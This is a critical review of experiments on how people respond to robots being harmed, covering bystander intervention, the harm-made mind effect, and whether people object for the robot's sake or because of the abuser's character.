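A stronger P3 doesn't necessarily mean that someone feels for the robot. According to earlier research cited by Suzuki and colleagues, the late response to painful pictures shrinks when people don't pay attention to the pain. Their own participants occasionally had to judge whether a picture was painful, which people can do for robot hands without feeling anything for the robot. When the students rated the pictures afterwards, injury affected how much pain they thought the victim felt and how unpleasant they found the picture more for human hands than for robot hands.

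Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, showed 39 students photographs of ten human and ten robot faces, with or without a needle piercing them. A cap shone near-infrared light through the forehead to estimate activity in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in understanding and regulating emotions. Chin and colleagues found no difference in this activity between human and robot pain, but the experiment doesn't settle whether people respond to the two differently.

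Chin and colleagues also found no difference between responses to faces with a needle and faces without one, even when the faces were human. If the method can't detect a response to a needle in a person's face, it can't show whether people respond to robots in the same way. Chin and colleagues compare their result to the Pleo scans. In their discussion, they say those scans showed no difference between human and robot victims, but in their introduction they correctly say that the violent clips did produce one.

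The students' ratings are more informative. They rated human faces as being in more pain than robot faces overall, but the needle raised the ratings by almost the same amount for both. This conflicts with the ratings of hands. In an earlier online survey by Chin and colleagues, "pain" was also the most common word for both kinds of pierced face (179 of 1,550 words for robots and 167 of 1,546 for humans). But the survey asked what the face was feeling, which encourages people to name a feeling even if they don't think robots have any.

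Chin and colleagues also report that students who tend to get distressed by other people's suffering had stronger prefrontal responses to pierced faces, both human and robot. They corrected for testing 20 positions on the head, but not for repeating the analysis with four empathy scales and two blood signals. These eight sets of tests can have up to a one-in-three chance of at least one false positive, so the finding needs replication before anyone weighs it against Riek and colleagues' finding that general empathy doesn't matter.

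### Insulting a robot and insulting a laptop

People might respond to a mistreated robot only because they dislike watching someone lose his temper at anything. Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues (2017) tested this in *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners*. Small groups chose which supplies to save from a shipwreck and then dictated their choices to either a Nao, a small humanoid robot, or a laptop that displayed a similar face. A hidden operator made the machine get two answers wrong. An actor posing as a member of the group either corrected it neutrally or insulted it, for instance by calling it stupid.

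Eighty people took part, 20 in each of the four conditions. Those who saw the actor insult the robot perceived more mistreatment and felt more sympathy than those who saw him insult the laptop. Carlson and colleagues write in their abstract that participants observed mistreatment of the robot but not of the computer. That is too strong, because they note in their discussion that people also perceived more mistreatment when the actor insulted the laptop than when he was neutral. They also asked participants for a yes-or-no answer before defining mistreatment, and the difference on that question narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058).

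The four conditions together accounted for about 37% of the variation in perceived mistreatment but only 11% of the variation in sympathy. These figures are rough conversions from the published test statistics, and both combine the effect of the machine with the effect of the insults. People evidently recognised the actor's nastiness much more readily than they felt sorry for his target, and even the insulted robot got only mild sympathy.

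The robot also waved, and when it apologised for a mistake it hid its face in its arm as if wiping away tears. The laptop couldn't do either, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of having a body from the effect of acting hurt. Participants were also much less familiar with robots than with computers. Three-quarters of those who saw the insulted robot were women, although Carlson and colleagues found no significant difference between men's and women's answers.

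Participants took part in groups of three or four, but Carlson and colleagues analysed them as if they had taken part separately. Each condition had only about five to seven groups. If one group laughed at the actor or found him especially unpleasant, this would have affected several scores at once, so the published p-values are probably too small.

Participants also attributed more emotion to the insulted robot than to the one the actor treated neutrally, although both made the same tearful gesture. Carlson and colleagues did not include a human victim for comparison.

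### Who steps in

*Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 48 people each sat at a table with an actor and Cozmo, a small toy robot. The participant and the actor had to memorise letters in Braille. Whenever the actor made a mistake, he abused the robot. He began with insults such as "stupid toy" and ended by shaking Cozmo and knocking it over. The experimenter had left the room so that her presence wouldn't influence the participants.

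Forty-five of the 48 bystanders set the robot upright again. Thirty-eight of them did so in front of the actor, after about seven seconds on average. Twenty-seven made a remark that discouraged the abuse, such as "Does it really bother you that much?", but nobody told the actor outright to stop.

Whether most participants intervened depends on how intervening is defined. Twenty-seven thought they had intervened, but in the video, ten of them neither spoke up nor moved or touched the robot in response to the abuse. Those ten may have counted setting the robot upright as intervening. Nineteen others had set it upright but said they hadn't intervened.

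Tan and colleagues cite research in which children stepped in during 20% to 25% of bullying episodes. Their own figure is much higher, at 94%, but a child who defends a classmate may become the next victim, while standing a toy back up takes little effort and carries little risk. Most people would probably also pick up a fallen lamp. Participants' explanations suggest that concern for the robot was only part of their motivation. Tan and colleagues sorted 68 explanations, 41 for setting the robot upright and 27 for intervening, and some fitted more than one category.

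| Reason for acting | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Felt bad for the robot | 18 |
| Wanted the robot to work | 14 |
| The treatment didn't seem right | 11 |
| For the good of the experiment | 10 |
| To avoid a broken robot | 9 |
| Wanted things orderly | 6 |
| Found the robot annoying | 5 |
| Other | 11 |

Tan and colleagues also varied how Cozmo reacted. The robot either ignored the abuse, looked sad and shut down for 15 seconds, or acted sad and later angry. Participants rated the actor's verbal mistreatment as worse when the robot shut down (6.63 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 5.1 for the other two reactions). They were also more distressed when it shut down than when it acted sad and angry (5.71 versus 4.46). The robot's reaction had no detectable effect on how many people intervened, although nearly everyone set the robot upright, so that measure had little room to rise. Tan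 and colleagues still conclude that shutting down seemed the most effective way to motivate people to help, but their results show only that it made the abuse seem worse and participants more distressed.

The robot's emotional display seems to have backfired for some people, since all five explanations that called the robot annoying came from participants who had heard its angry noises. Sad noises may have a different effect, at least on the person doing the harm. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes more recent experiments in which Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University asked people to shake a robot. People were more likely to feel guilty when the robot made a pitiful crying sound or widened its eyes than when it didn't react.

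### When other robots look sad

Connolly, Mocz and colleagues (2020), in *Prompting Prosocial Human Interventions in Response to Robot Mistreatment*, tried using other robots to prompt people to intervene when a robot was mistreated. A participant and an actor built structures from wooden blocks with three Cozmo robots. One robot kept making mistakes, and the actor insulted it, shook it and threw it across the table. Each time, it looked sad and shut down for ten seconds. For some participants, the other two robots did nothing. For the rest, those two robots turned towards the victim and looked sad.

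People were more likely to intervene when the other robots looked sad. A web article, *People Are More Likely To Empathize With Robots That Display Emotions*, reports that 9 of 15 people intervened when the robots looked sad, compared with 3 of 15 when they did not, and that some participants told the actor to stop. If those numbers are right, the evidence is borderline. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.03, but Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable with so few people, gives about 0.06.

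The researcher's own remark is also a simpler explanation than the robots' sadness. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* reports that the researcher told participants that the other robots "looked sad for him". That remark invites a reply and makes it easier to object without seeming odd. To know what the robots' expressions added, researchers would need to make a similar remark in both conditions or in neither.

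In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, Marynel Vázquez, who worked on both Cozmo experiments, recommended that abused robots express sadness and shut down, and said the strategy had also been effective in the second experiment. But the abused robot shut down in both of that experiment's conditions, so its results can't show whether shutting down helped.

Connolly and colleagues found that the sad robots led more people to intervene but didn't make people think the abuse was worse or report more empathy for the victim. Tan and colleagues found that people were more distressed when the robot shut down but no more likely to intervene. Both experiments were small, but they give little reason to assume that making people feel worse for a robot will also make them defend it. Neither team reported anger as a separate measure, so the results can't show whether the angriest bystanders are the ones who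 act.

The only evidence directly comparing robot and human victims is what people say they would do. In *Can Robots Be Bullied?*, Sanoubari, Young and colleagues (2021) asked people online about the bullying of a robot and of a human. Most described both as wrong, but they were less willing to intervene for the robot.

Bystanders who don't intervene may still care about the robot. Six participants in the experiment by Connolly and colleagues thought intervention was unnecessary because the robots had no feelings or the abuse wouldn't break the victim. Five others felt shy, scared or uncomfortable about confronting the actor. Some participants in the earlier experiment didn't think it was their place to correct a stranger, and one mentioned a "fear of being judged for caring about the robot". People who see a person being abused may also be shy or afraid, but they're unlikely to worry that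 caring about the victim will make them look silly.

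## Whether seeing a robot harmed makes people see a mind in it

Some bystanders in the second Cozmo experiment thought there was no need to intervene because robots have no feelings. In this reasoning, people first decide whether a robot can suffer, and then use that to judge whether hurting it is wrong. Some psychologists think the order can also be reversed, so that people who see someone wrong a robot start to attribute feelings to it.

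Nobody can observe another mind directly. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) conclude that the existence of other minds is "a matter of perception", and their examples of ambiguous cases include a fetus, a patient in a persistent vegetative state and the computer Watson. When an entity provides little evidence of whether it has a mind, what happens to it could affect how much mind people see in it.

### Dyadic completion, step by step

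The proposed process is dyadic completion, which relies on the moral template of agent and patient and has four steps:

1. An observer sees someone harm a robot on purpose.
2. The act looks like a moral wrong, and the observer's template for moral wrongs calls for a victim.
3. The robot is the obvious candidate, so the observer credits it with what a victim needs, the capacity to feel pain.
4. Having granted the robot pain, the observer also credits it with more mind in general.

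Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner tested this in *The harm-made mind* (2013), which gave the effect its name. In most of their five studies, people read either a harmful or a harmless version of a story about an entity with little or no mind. Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* describes three of the victims. A nurse starves Ann, a patient in a permanent vegetative state, to collect money promised by a relative. A mortician violates a corpse. A caretaker uses a scalpel to stab the sensors of George, a "highly complex social robot".

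People who read the harmful versions attributed more mind to the victims. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, they attributed emotions, hunger, self-control and planning as well as pain. Ward concluded that morality leads people to see minds, rather than the reverse.

The fifth study found the opposite effect. People who read that a boss had physically abused Sharon, a fully conscious woman, attributed less mind and less capacity for pain to her than did people who read that the boss had behaved normally. Ward and his colleagues concluded that harm reduces the mind people see in victims who had a full one to begin with and increases it in victims who had little or none, which would include robots. This applies only to robots that suffer harm. Swiderska and Küster found in *Robots as Malevolent Moral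 Agents* (2020) that people dehumanise robots that cause it.

### George and the scalpel

The most careful tests of the effect in robots are two experiments by Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), reported in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*. They preregistered both experiments, publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They suspected that the original story had inflated the effect by giving George "surprising emotional capabilities".

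They therefore varied both George's emotional abilities and how the robot was treated, in a 2 by 2 design. Half the participants read that George can detect and show emotions such as happiness, surprise and fear, and the other half that it has no emotional abilities. In each half, some read that a Dr. Richardson frequently re-oils the robot's circuits, and others that he frequently stabs a scalpel into its sensors.

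The first experiment had 429 participants and used the original wording about harm, in which Dr. Richardson, the caretaker of a robot named George, stabs it because he envies its creator. This makes the test less clear, since a reader could take the creator to be the real victim. In the second experiment, with 677 new participants, Dr. Richardson is himself the creator and stabs George because he is bored with its upkeep. The new text also stressed that he knew he was harming the robot.

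Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that George can feel pain. They also rated 18 other capacities, such as fear and planning, and Wieringa and colleagues averaged these into a score for mind.

| Mean rating | Pain, stabbed | Pain, oiled | Mind, stabbed | Mind, oiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, emotional George | 2.95 | 2.61 | 3.76 | 3.82 |
| Experiment 1, unemotional George | 2.09 | 1.84 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
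| Experiment 2, emotional George | 2.73 | 2.14 | 3.39 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 2, unemotional George | 1.57 | 1.34 | 2.17 | 2.00 |

Stabbing raised the pain ratings slightly in both experiments, by roughly 0.24 standard deviations in the first and 0.29 in the second. The smallest effect Ward and his co-workers had reported was 0.38. Harm explained about 1% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment and 2% in the second, once the effect of George's emotional abilities was set aside (partial eta squared of 0.01 and 0.02).

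The average pain rating was also below the midpoint of 4 in every condition. The main change was that fewer people strongly disagreed that George can feel pain. Harm seems to have made some readers less certain that the robot feels nothing, which is far from believing that it suffers.

George's emotional abilities had a much larger effect on perceived pain (partial eta squared of 0.08 and 0.14). Wieringa and colleagues had also expected harm to raise perceived pain more when George was emotional, but they found no reliable evidence of this. In the second experiment, stabbing raised the pain rating by 0.59 points for the emotional robot and by 0.23 for the other, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Even with 677 people, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 points or more, so a moderate difference remains possible.

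Readers may also have raised their pain ratings without dyadic completion. Dr. Richardson knows the robot, George, well, and his stabbing it out of spite suggests he thinks it will mind. A reader could reasonably treat this as evidence that George feels pain, especially in the second experiment, where the text stressed that Richardson knew his actions were harmful. A story about accidental damage would help to separate the two explanations, although Ward and his co-workers' finding that unintentional harm lacks the effect of intentional harm fits both. It fits the simpler inference from Richardson's behaviour because an accident is no evidence of what the person thinks the robot can feel.

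### Two paths that cancel out

The last step of dyadic completion, from attributing pain to attributing mind in general, did not replicate in the comparison between groups. People who read about the stabbing gave George almost the same mind score as people who read about the oiling. Wieringa and colleagues nevertheless report, based on a mediation analysis, that harm affected perceived mind in two opposite ways.

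Mediation analysis separates the part of harm's effect on mind scores that goes through pain, called the *indirect* effect, from the rest. The indirect effect is the amount by which harm raises the pain rating, multiplied by the amount by which the mind score rises with each extra point of pain. In the first experiment, harm raised the pain rating by about 0.30 points, and each point of pain was associated with a mind score about 0.42 points higher, so the indirect effect was about 0.13. In the second, the figures were about 0.41 and 0.49, so the indirect effect was about 0.20.

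The *direct* effect is the difference that remains in how much mind the two groups attribute to the robot when their pain ratings are held equal. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

| Effect of harm on perceived mind | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect, through pain | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Direct | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The indirect and direct effects are statistically significant in both experiments, but the total effects are not. The confidence intervals for the totals have an upper limit of +0.15, so any overall increase in perceived mind is probably less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. This pattern is called *suppression*, because each effect masks the other. Wieringa and colleagues conclude that people may humanise and dehumanise a harmed robot at the same time, and they offer three possible reasons for the dehumanisation.

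One explanation is that people deny a victim's mind to justify the harm, as many meat-eaters do with the animals they eat. But meat-eaters benefit from the practice they are defending, while the readers had no stake in Dr. Richardson's conduct, and their other answers show that they condemned it.

Alternatively, people might complete the dyad automatically, then correct themselves when they remember that George is a machine. Wieringa and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people see fewer victims in offensive but harmless acts when they have time to think than when they have to answer quickly. The readers had plenty of time, so this is plausible. But it's unclear why reflection would lower their ratings of George's other capacities without removing the extra pain they attributed to the robot, when pain is the capacity that people most readily deny to a machine. Putting some readers under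 time pressure could test this explanation.

The third suggestion is that a robot with emotions is eerie and that people deny that it has a mind to feel less uneasy. If so, harm should lower the mind score more for the emotional George. In the second experiment, the score fell by 0.19 points for the emotional robot and rose by 0.17 for the other. In the first, it fell by only 0.06 for the emotional robot and didn't change for the other, so the evidence is weak. Wieringa and colleagues also didn't measure eeriness.

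But people may not be dehumanising the robot, because the same two paths can appear when harm affects only the pain rating. Suppose half the readers rate George 3 for pain and 4 for mind, and the other, more sceptical half rate it 2 and 3. Then suppose that reading about the stabbing adds one point to everyone's pain rating and changes nothing else.

Among people who rate George's pain at 3, those who read about the oiling are generous raters who give a mind score of 4. Those who read about the stabbing are sceptics who give a mind score of 3, and the stabbing raised their pain rating from 2. At equal pain ratings, the stabbed robot therefore seems to score a point lower on mind, even though the stabbing lowered nobody's mind score. The analysis would show an indirect effect of +1, a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of zero.

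This explanation requires the two paths to cancel almost exactly, as they did in both experiments. It would be a coincidence for two separate psychological processes to match so evenly twice. The simplest reading is therefore that harm slightly raised perceived pain and did not change the rest of perceived mind. The same caution applies to *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* (2022), by Grundke, Stein and Appel, which Wieringa and colleagues cite for a similar pair of opposed effects on how much people like a harmed robot.

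Wieringa and colleagues add that harm mainly reduced perceived *experience*, because its direct effect was significant for experience and not for agency. But the estimates are close (−0.19 and −0.22 for experience, −0.15 and −0.19 for agency), so the experiments don't show that the two dimensions differ. Their table also contains a probable misprint that makes the loss of experience look much larger. It lists the emotional George in the second experiment with a mean of 2.39 for experience when stabbed and 3.35 when oiled. The 2.39 is inconsistent with the table's mean for overall mind, which implies about 3.16.

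### Wrong with or without feelings

The moral judgements matter more than the pain ratings for understanding anger. Participants rated Dr. Richardson's actions from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right). On average, they rated the stabbing 2.33 in the first experiment and 2.72 in the second, and the oiling 5.14 and 5.15. Whether the action was harmful explained about half of the variation in these ratings, compared with 1% or 2% of the variation in perceived pain.

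People judged the stabbing about as wrong whether or not George could detect and simulate emotions. They were clearly more willing to believe that the emotional George felt pain, so if they condemned the stabbing because they thought the robot suffered, they should have condemned it much more in that case.

The robot's emotional abilities probably still made a small difference. In both experiments, the gap in wrongness between stabbing and oiling was somewhat larger for the emotional robot, though the result narrowly missed significance each time (p = 0.079 and 0.082). Combining the two results gives a p-value of about 0.01. But a rough conversion of the published statistics suggests that George's emotional abilities made the stabbing seem only 0.1 to 0.3 points worse, compared with a gap of 2.4 to 2.8 points between stabbing and oiling.

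The stories also mention that George can show emotions but don't describe it showing any as the scalpel goes in. A visible reaction may have more influence. In Wieringa's other experiments, a robot's visible reaction affected how guilty people felt about shaking it, though guilt about one's own actions may not carry over to judgements of someone else's.

Neither experiment measured anger, so we have to infer it from moral judgement. That inference is reasonable because these readers clearly thought Dr. Richardson had violated a norm. Wieringa and colleagues also mention that people who watched the toy dinosaur Pleo being tortured reported anger at the torturer. If people get angrier the more wrong they think an act is, they can be very angry about the abuse of a robot that they think feels almost nothing.

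The stabbing also lowered people's opinion of Dr. Richardson. Participants rated how *prosocial* he was using 16 statements, including one that he tries to help others. In the first experiment, people who had read about the stabbing rated him about 1.5 standard deviations lower than people who had read about the oiling. In the second, the difference was about 1.1 standard deviations. Both effects are several times larger than the effect on perceived pain.

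Part of the gap in the first experiment may come from Dr. Richardson's envy, which is unattractive whether or not he harms the robot. The comparison is also with a man who looks after his robot, so some of the difference could be credit for kindness. In the second experiment, people thought better of the man for oiling an emotional George than an unemotional one (3.40 versus 3.06 on a five-point scale). But judging from the published means, he scored about 2.5 for stabbing George, whether or not it had emotions.

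### A burn, a taser and a flower

*Seeing the mind of robots* (Küster and Swiderska, 2020) used computer-generated pictures rather than written stories, which invite readers to reason about a robot. Each of 253 participants saw one picture of a human or robotic face with a neutral expression. A hand pointed a taser at the face or offered it a flower, and the face either had a burn on one side or was unharmed.

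People attributed more mind and more capacity for pain to the burned faces than to the unharmed ones (partial eta squared of 0.03 and 0.04). Küster and Swiderska interpret this as a harm-made mind effect for both humans and robots, because it didn't differ significantly between them. But the evidence for robots alone is weak. The burn raised the robot's mind score by 0.28 points in the taser pictures and 0.16 in the flower pictures, and with about 32 people per picture, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

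Most of the overall effect on mind came from the human face with the flower, which scored 5.37 with the burn and 4.05 without it. This also fits poorly with the story of Sharon, since harm should have lowered a human victim's mind score. But the human face was an avatar, so participants may not have thought it had a full mind to begin with.

The intention behind the gesture had no detectable effect on perceived mind or pain. Dyadic completion requires a wrongdoer, so it doesn't easily explain why a burn raised a face's perceived pain about as much when the other person held out a flower as when they held a taser. Küster and Swiderska suggest that any strong intention, kind or cruel, might complete the dyad. They couldn't test this because every picture included a hand with a taser or a flower. A burn may also make a robotic face look more like flesh, which could raise its perceived capacity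 for pain without any moral judgement.

Intention did affect the moral ratings. People judged pointing the taser at the human clearly wrong (2.29 on a seven-point scale), but pointing it at the robot only slightly wrong (3.63). Whether the victim was a human or a robot therefore mattered a good deal, even though a robot's emotional abilities hardly mattered in the stories about George. Küster and Swiderska can't say which difference explains this, because humans and robots differ in legal status, family and much else besides the capacity for pain.

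Their mediation analysis showed no paths with opposite effects. The burn influenced how much mind people saw in the robot about equally through perceived pain and through empathy, with almost no direct effect. But the confidence interval for the direct effect runs from −0.30 to 0.20, which includes the negative effects that Wieringa and colleagues found, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

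### Helping a robot

If people complete moral dyads in general, a good deed should also make them see a mind in whoever receives it. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, tested this with 129 people in Japan, mostly acquaintances of students and researchers. Participants read about a relative's humanlike housework robot, HK-12, which breaks down and is then either repaired or just moved to the next room. Half the participants imagined doing this themselves, and half imagined watching the relative do it.

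Tanibe and colleagues focused on the capacity for pleasure, which they took to be necessary for receiving kindness, just as the capacity for pain is necessary for being a victim. People who imagined repairing the robot attributed more capacity for pleasure to it than people who imagined moving it (p = 0.004). Among people who imagined watching, the repair made no significant difference (p = 0.87).

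Helpers also attributed more moral rights to the robot (they agreed more, for example, that it deserves protection from harm) and were more reluctant to throw it away, but they weren't detectably more reluctant to hit it with a bat. These results are less certain than the one for pleasure. The difference between helpers and observers on moral rights was not statistically significant (p = 0.071), nor was the effect of helping on perceived experience as a whole (p = 0.087).

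Dyadic completion does not explain the difference between helpers and observers well, because an observer can also see both a benefactor and a beneficiary. Tanibe and colleagues had predicted a stronger effect for helpers because people are more aware of their own intentions than of other people's. But people may also value a thing more after putting effort into it, as they do with furniture they have assembled. That would explain why people were reluctant to throw HK-12 away after repairing it themselves, but not after watching a relative repair it.

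This result also matters for the George story, because the comparison group read about Dr. Richardson maintaining the robot. If seeing a robot treated kindly made people see more mind in it, that group's ratings would be too high and the effect of the stabbing would look too small. Tanibe and colleagues found no such effect on observers, so this is less of a worry, but a story in which Dr. Richardson leaves George alone would be a better comparison.

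### From judgement to mind, or from mind to judgement

There is some evidence of causation in both directions, though both effects look small for robots. Wieringa and colleagues assigned the stories at random, so reading about the harm caused the rise in perceived pain. This supports only a weaker version of Ward's claim that morality creates minds, because the rise was small and didn't extend to other mental capacities. It is also unclear whether moral judgement produced the rise, because the stabbing changed both how wrong the act was and what readers could infer about the robot.

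Wieringa and colleagues also assigned the descriptions of George at random, which tests the opposite direction: whether seeing a mind in a robot makes harming it seem worse. Giving George emotional abilities raised its perceived pain by about a point and made stabbing it seem at most slightly worse. In the second experiment, people who read about the stabbing of an unemotional George rated its capacity for pain at 1.57 out of 7, close to the lowest possible answer, but still thought the stabbing was wrong. Most of their condemnation must therefore have come from something other than a belief that George could feel pain.

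Tanibe and colleagues found that perceived pleasure statistically accounted for the effect of helping a robot on the moral rights people gave it. This might suggest that people see a mind in the robot before they grant it rights. But the researchers varied only the help, so they can't show that perceived pleasure caused the change in rights. Helping might have made people fonder of the robot, and fondness could have raised both ratings.

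Whether people think a robot has feelings may matter more when they have to decide what to do to it than when they judge what someone else did. Wieringa and colleagues cite one experiment in which people were less willing to sacrifice a robot to save a group of humans if they attributed feelings to it, and another in which people hesitated longer before striking a bug-shaped robot with a hammer after reading about its preferences and experiences. A reader can condemn Dr. Richardson without giving anything up, and so doesn't need to decide whether George can feel, but that question is harder to avoid for someone who has to choose between a robot and a person.

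## Whether people object for the robot's sake or because of the abuser's character

Readers who condemn Dr. Richardson for stabbing the robot George may think he wronged George. Or they may think George felt nothing, and dislike Richardson for stabbing a robot because he was bored with it. Both groups could give the same ratings of anger or wrongness, so researchers need other evidence to tell the two motives apart.

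The *patient reading* is that people get angry when someone abuses a robot because they treat the robot as a moral patient, whose welfare counts for its own sake. The *character reading* is that they get angry because of what the act reveals about the abuser, or what it might lead the abuser to do to someone else.

The view that people object because of the abuser's character goes back to Immanuel Kant's argument about animals. *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* (Mamak, 2021) quotes Kant's example of a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn a living for him. Kant thought the man breaches no duty to the dog, but "damages the kindly and humane qualities in himself", which he needs for his duties to other people. Philosophers call the duty to treat the dog well an *indirect duty*, because it concerns the dog but the man owes it to people. Several writers, including the robot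 ethicist Kate Darling, have extended the argument from animals to robots.

Kant thought cruelty to animals hardens people, so that they later treat other people worse. He also thought it was a sign that somebody is already hard towards people. These claims need different evidence, because cruelty could be a reliable sign even if it never changed anyone. Someone who believes either claim has a reason to be angry about robot abuse, even if they don't think the robot feels anything.

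### What each reading predicts

Suppose two groups watch the same man kick the same robot in the same way, but only one group believes the robot can feel. If people object for the robot's sake, that group should be angrier, because it thinks the kick did more harm.

If people object because of the man's character, their anger should depend on what he believes about the robot. If he thinks the robot is a mere machine, his kick shows the same thing about him whether or not he is right, so the two groups should be equally angry. If he thinks it can feel, he is willing to cause pain, and people should think worse of him even if he is mistaken.

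Many experiments are hard to interpret because a description that makes a robot seem sentient to participants usually implies that the abuser knows about it too. More anger is then expected whether people object for the robot's sake or because of the abuser's character. In the George experiments, however, the robot's emotional abilities made the stabbing seem at most slightly worse, while the stabbing itself greatly lowered people's opinion of Dr. Richardson. This counts against concern for the robot as the main explanation, at least for written stories.

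### Choosing which machine it is worse to harm

Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) provide stronger support for the view that people object for the robot's sake. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, they ran a *conjoint experiment*, a method most common in marketing. People repeatedly choose between two options with randomly varied features, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters.

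Ladak and colleagues showed 1,163 people in the United States 13 pairs of "artificial beings". A table listed seven features of each being, drawn from a set of 11. In one pair, the first being cooperated with humans to a great extent, had a robot-like body and served as a subject of scientific experiments. The second cooperated only somewhat, but had a humanlike body and provided companionship. For each pair, participants chose the being that would be "more morally wrong for you to harm".

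The researchers estimated how much each feature raised the chance that participants would choose a being, averaged over all the other features. The table shows the main estimates. Except in the two rows about bodies, the estimates compare having a feature "to a great extent" with not having it at all.

| Feature | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
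| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Humanlike body rather than no body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Behaves autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Robot-like body rather than no body | 6.6 |

If the effects are additive, about 72% of the time people would choose a being that expresses emotions over an otherwise similar one that doesn't. Humanlike form also matters in itself, since a humanlike body added about nine points more than a robot-like one.

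Ladak and colleagues class the top four features as prosocial and conclude that prosociality matters most. They suggest that people see AIs as threatening and so care about them only if their intentions seem good. But expressing emotions isn't necessarily prosocial, as when a robot screams because somebody hits it. People may care about emotional expression because they take it as evidence of feeling, which would fit the patient reading better.

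The other results fit a simple version of that reading less well. Trying to avoid damage is a fairly direct sign that something can suffer, but it had only about half the effect of acting on moral judgments. The effect of moral judgment also fits poorly with moral typecasting, which predicts that people will see a moral agent as less of a moral patient.

The question in this experiment is about harm that participants would do themselves, so dislike of an abuser can't explain their choices. Ladak and colleagues also asked 20 new participants to explain their choices, and almost half had chosen beings that seemed more human. Their reasons were mostly about the beings rather than about particular ways of harming them.

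Even so, concern about the abuser's character can explain several of these effects. If cruelty hardens people, harming something humanlike should harden them more than harming something that looks like a filing cabinet. Harming a being that has been cooperative also shows ingratitude, which is a fault in the abuser.

The size of the effects can also mislead, because participants had to choose one of the two beings. Suppose everyone rates the wrongness of harming an emotional robot at 2.2 out of 7 and an unemotional one at 2.1. Everyone would choose the emotional robot, although they think harming either is hardly wrong. A difference of 22 percentage points in this experiment is therefore compatible with the very small differences in the ratings of Dr. Richardson's conduct. The experiment shows that emotional expression influences which being people put first, but it doesn't measure how much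 they care about either.

Ladak and colleagues also didn't vary sentience itself. They described behavior such as expressing emotions but avoided saying that the beings felt anything, because some people think an AI never could. Participants who chose the emotionally expressive being may not have believed it had feelings.

### Sacrificing a robot to save people

Moral dilemmas also remove cruelty, because the person who harms the robot is trying to save lives. LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019) describes experiments by Sari Nijssen, Markus Paulus and their colleagues, in which people decided whether to put one individual at risk to save a group of injured humans. The individual was a human, a humanlike robot or a robot that was clearly a machine. Some participants first read a story that presented the robot as compassionate, or as having its own thoughts and experiences.

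People were less willing to sacrifice the robot when its looks or its story made it seem more human. *Caring About Robots* (2019), a blog post about the research, reports that they were still more willing to sacrifice robots than humans. In the second experiment, Nijssen and her co-workers found that stories about a robot's feelings had a larger effect than stories about its ability to act on its own initiative.

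Indirect duties don't easily explain this. Mamak points out that such dilemmas are easy on Kant's view, since we should save the humans because only they have moral status of their own. Someone who opposes robot abuse purely for the sake of people therefore has no good reason to hesitate. The results suggest that some participants gave the robot moral weight of its own, though they may also have been reluctant to do something that felt like killing.

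LMU also reports that "many" participants were ready to sacrifice the injured humans to spare a robot with emotional qualities, but gives no number. The choice was also hypothetical, so sparing the robot had no real consequences. Mamak, a legal scholar, takes the finding seriously and warns that hesitating to sacrifice a robot could be a crime where the law requires people to save human life. He suggests that manufacturers might have to mark robots so that drivers can tell them from humans in an emergency.

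When people choose only between robots, a robot's usefulness seems to matter more than its perceived feelings. *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function* (Wang and Krumhuber, 2018) showed that people attribute more emotion to robots with a social purpose. In one study, companion and carer robots scored 25.9 out of 100 for emotion, while robots in sales and similar jobs scored 13.5. Both kinds scored about 68 for cognition.

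Wang and Krumhuber then asked 110 people to imagine that an electromagnetic shock was about to hit four robots and that they could shield only three. Participants rated how willing they were to sacrifice each robot, and how much pain and sadness it would feel, on scales from 0 to 7.

| Robot's value to people | Perceived pain and sadness | Willingness to sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| High social value | 3.62 | 2.95 |
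| Low social value | 2.43 | 5.56 |
| High economic value | 2.29 | 3.60 |
| Low economic value | 2.35 | 5.45 |

People were least willing to sacrifice the robot with high social value, which they also thought would suffer most. Wang and Krumhuber conclude that social value gives robots rights as moral patients. But people were also 1.85 points less willing to sacrifice the robot with high economic value than the one with low economic value, though they rated the two almost the same for pain and sadness. That gap is nearly three times the 0.65-point gap between the two high-value robots. Participants were evidently trying to save the robots most useful to people, and concern for the robots' feelings can explain only a small part of the pattern.

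Wang and Krumhuber also found that people were less willing to sacrifice a robot if they thought it would suffer more (r = −0.33). That correlation combines four ratings from each person and doesn't take the robots' usefulness into account, so it probably overstates the influence of perceived suffering.

### A robot with a story

In Darling and her co-workers' experiment, people had to hit a bug-shaped robot with a hammer themselves, and they hesitated longer if they had read a story about the robot's preferences. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, apparently refers to the same experiment when she adds that the story's effect may depend on the person having a lot of empathy.

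If empathy plays a role in people's objections, that supports the view that they object for the robot's sake, because people feel empathy for the victim. Riek and colleagues found no such role for general empathy, but it may matter more when people are about to hit a robot themselves than when they watch someone else do it.

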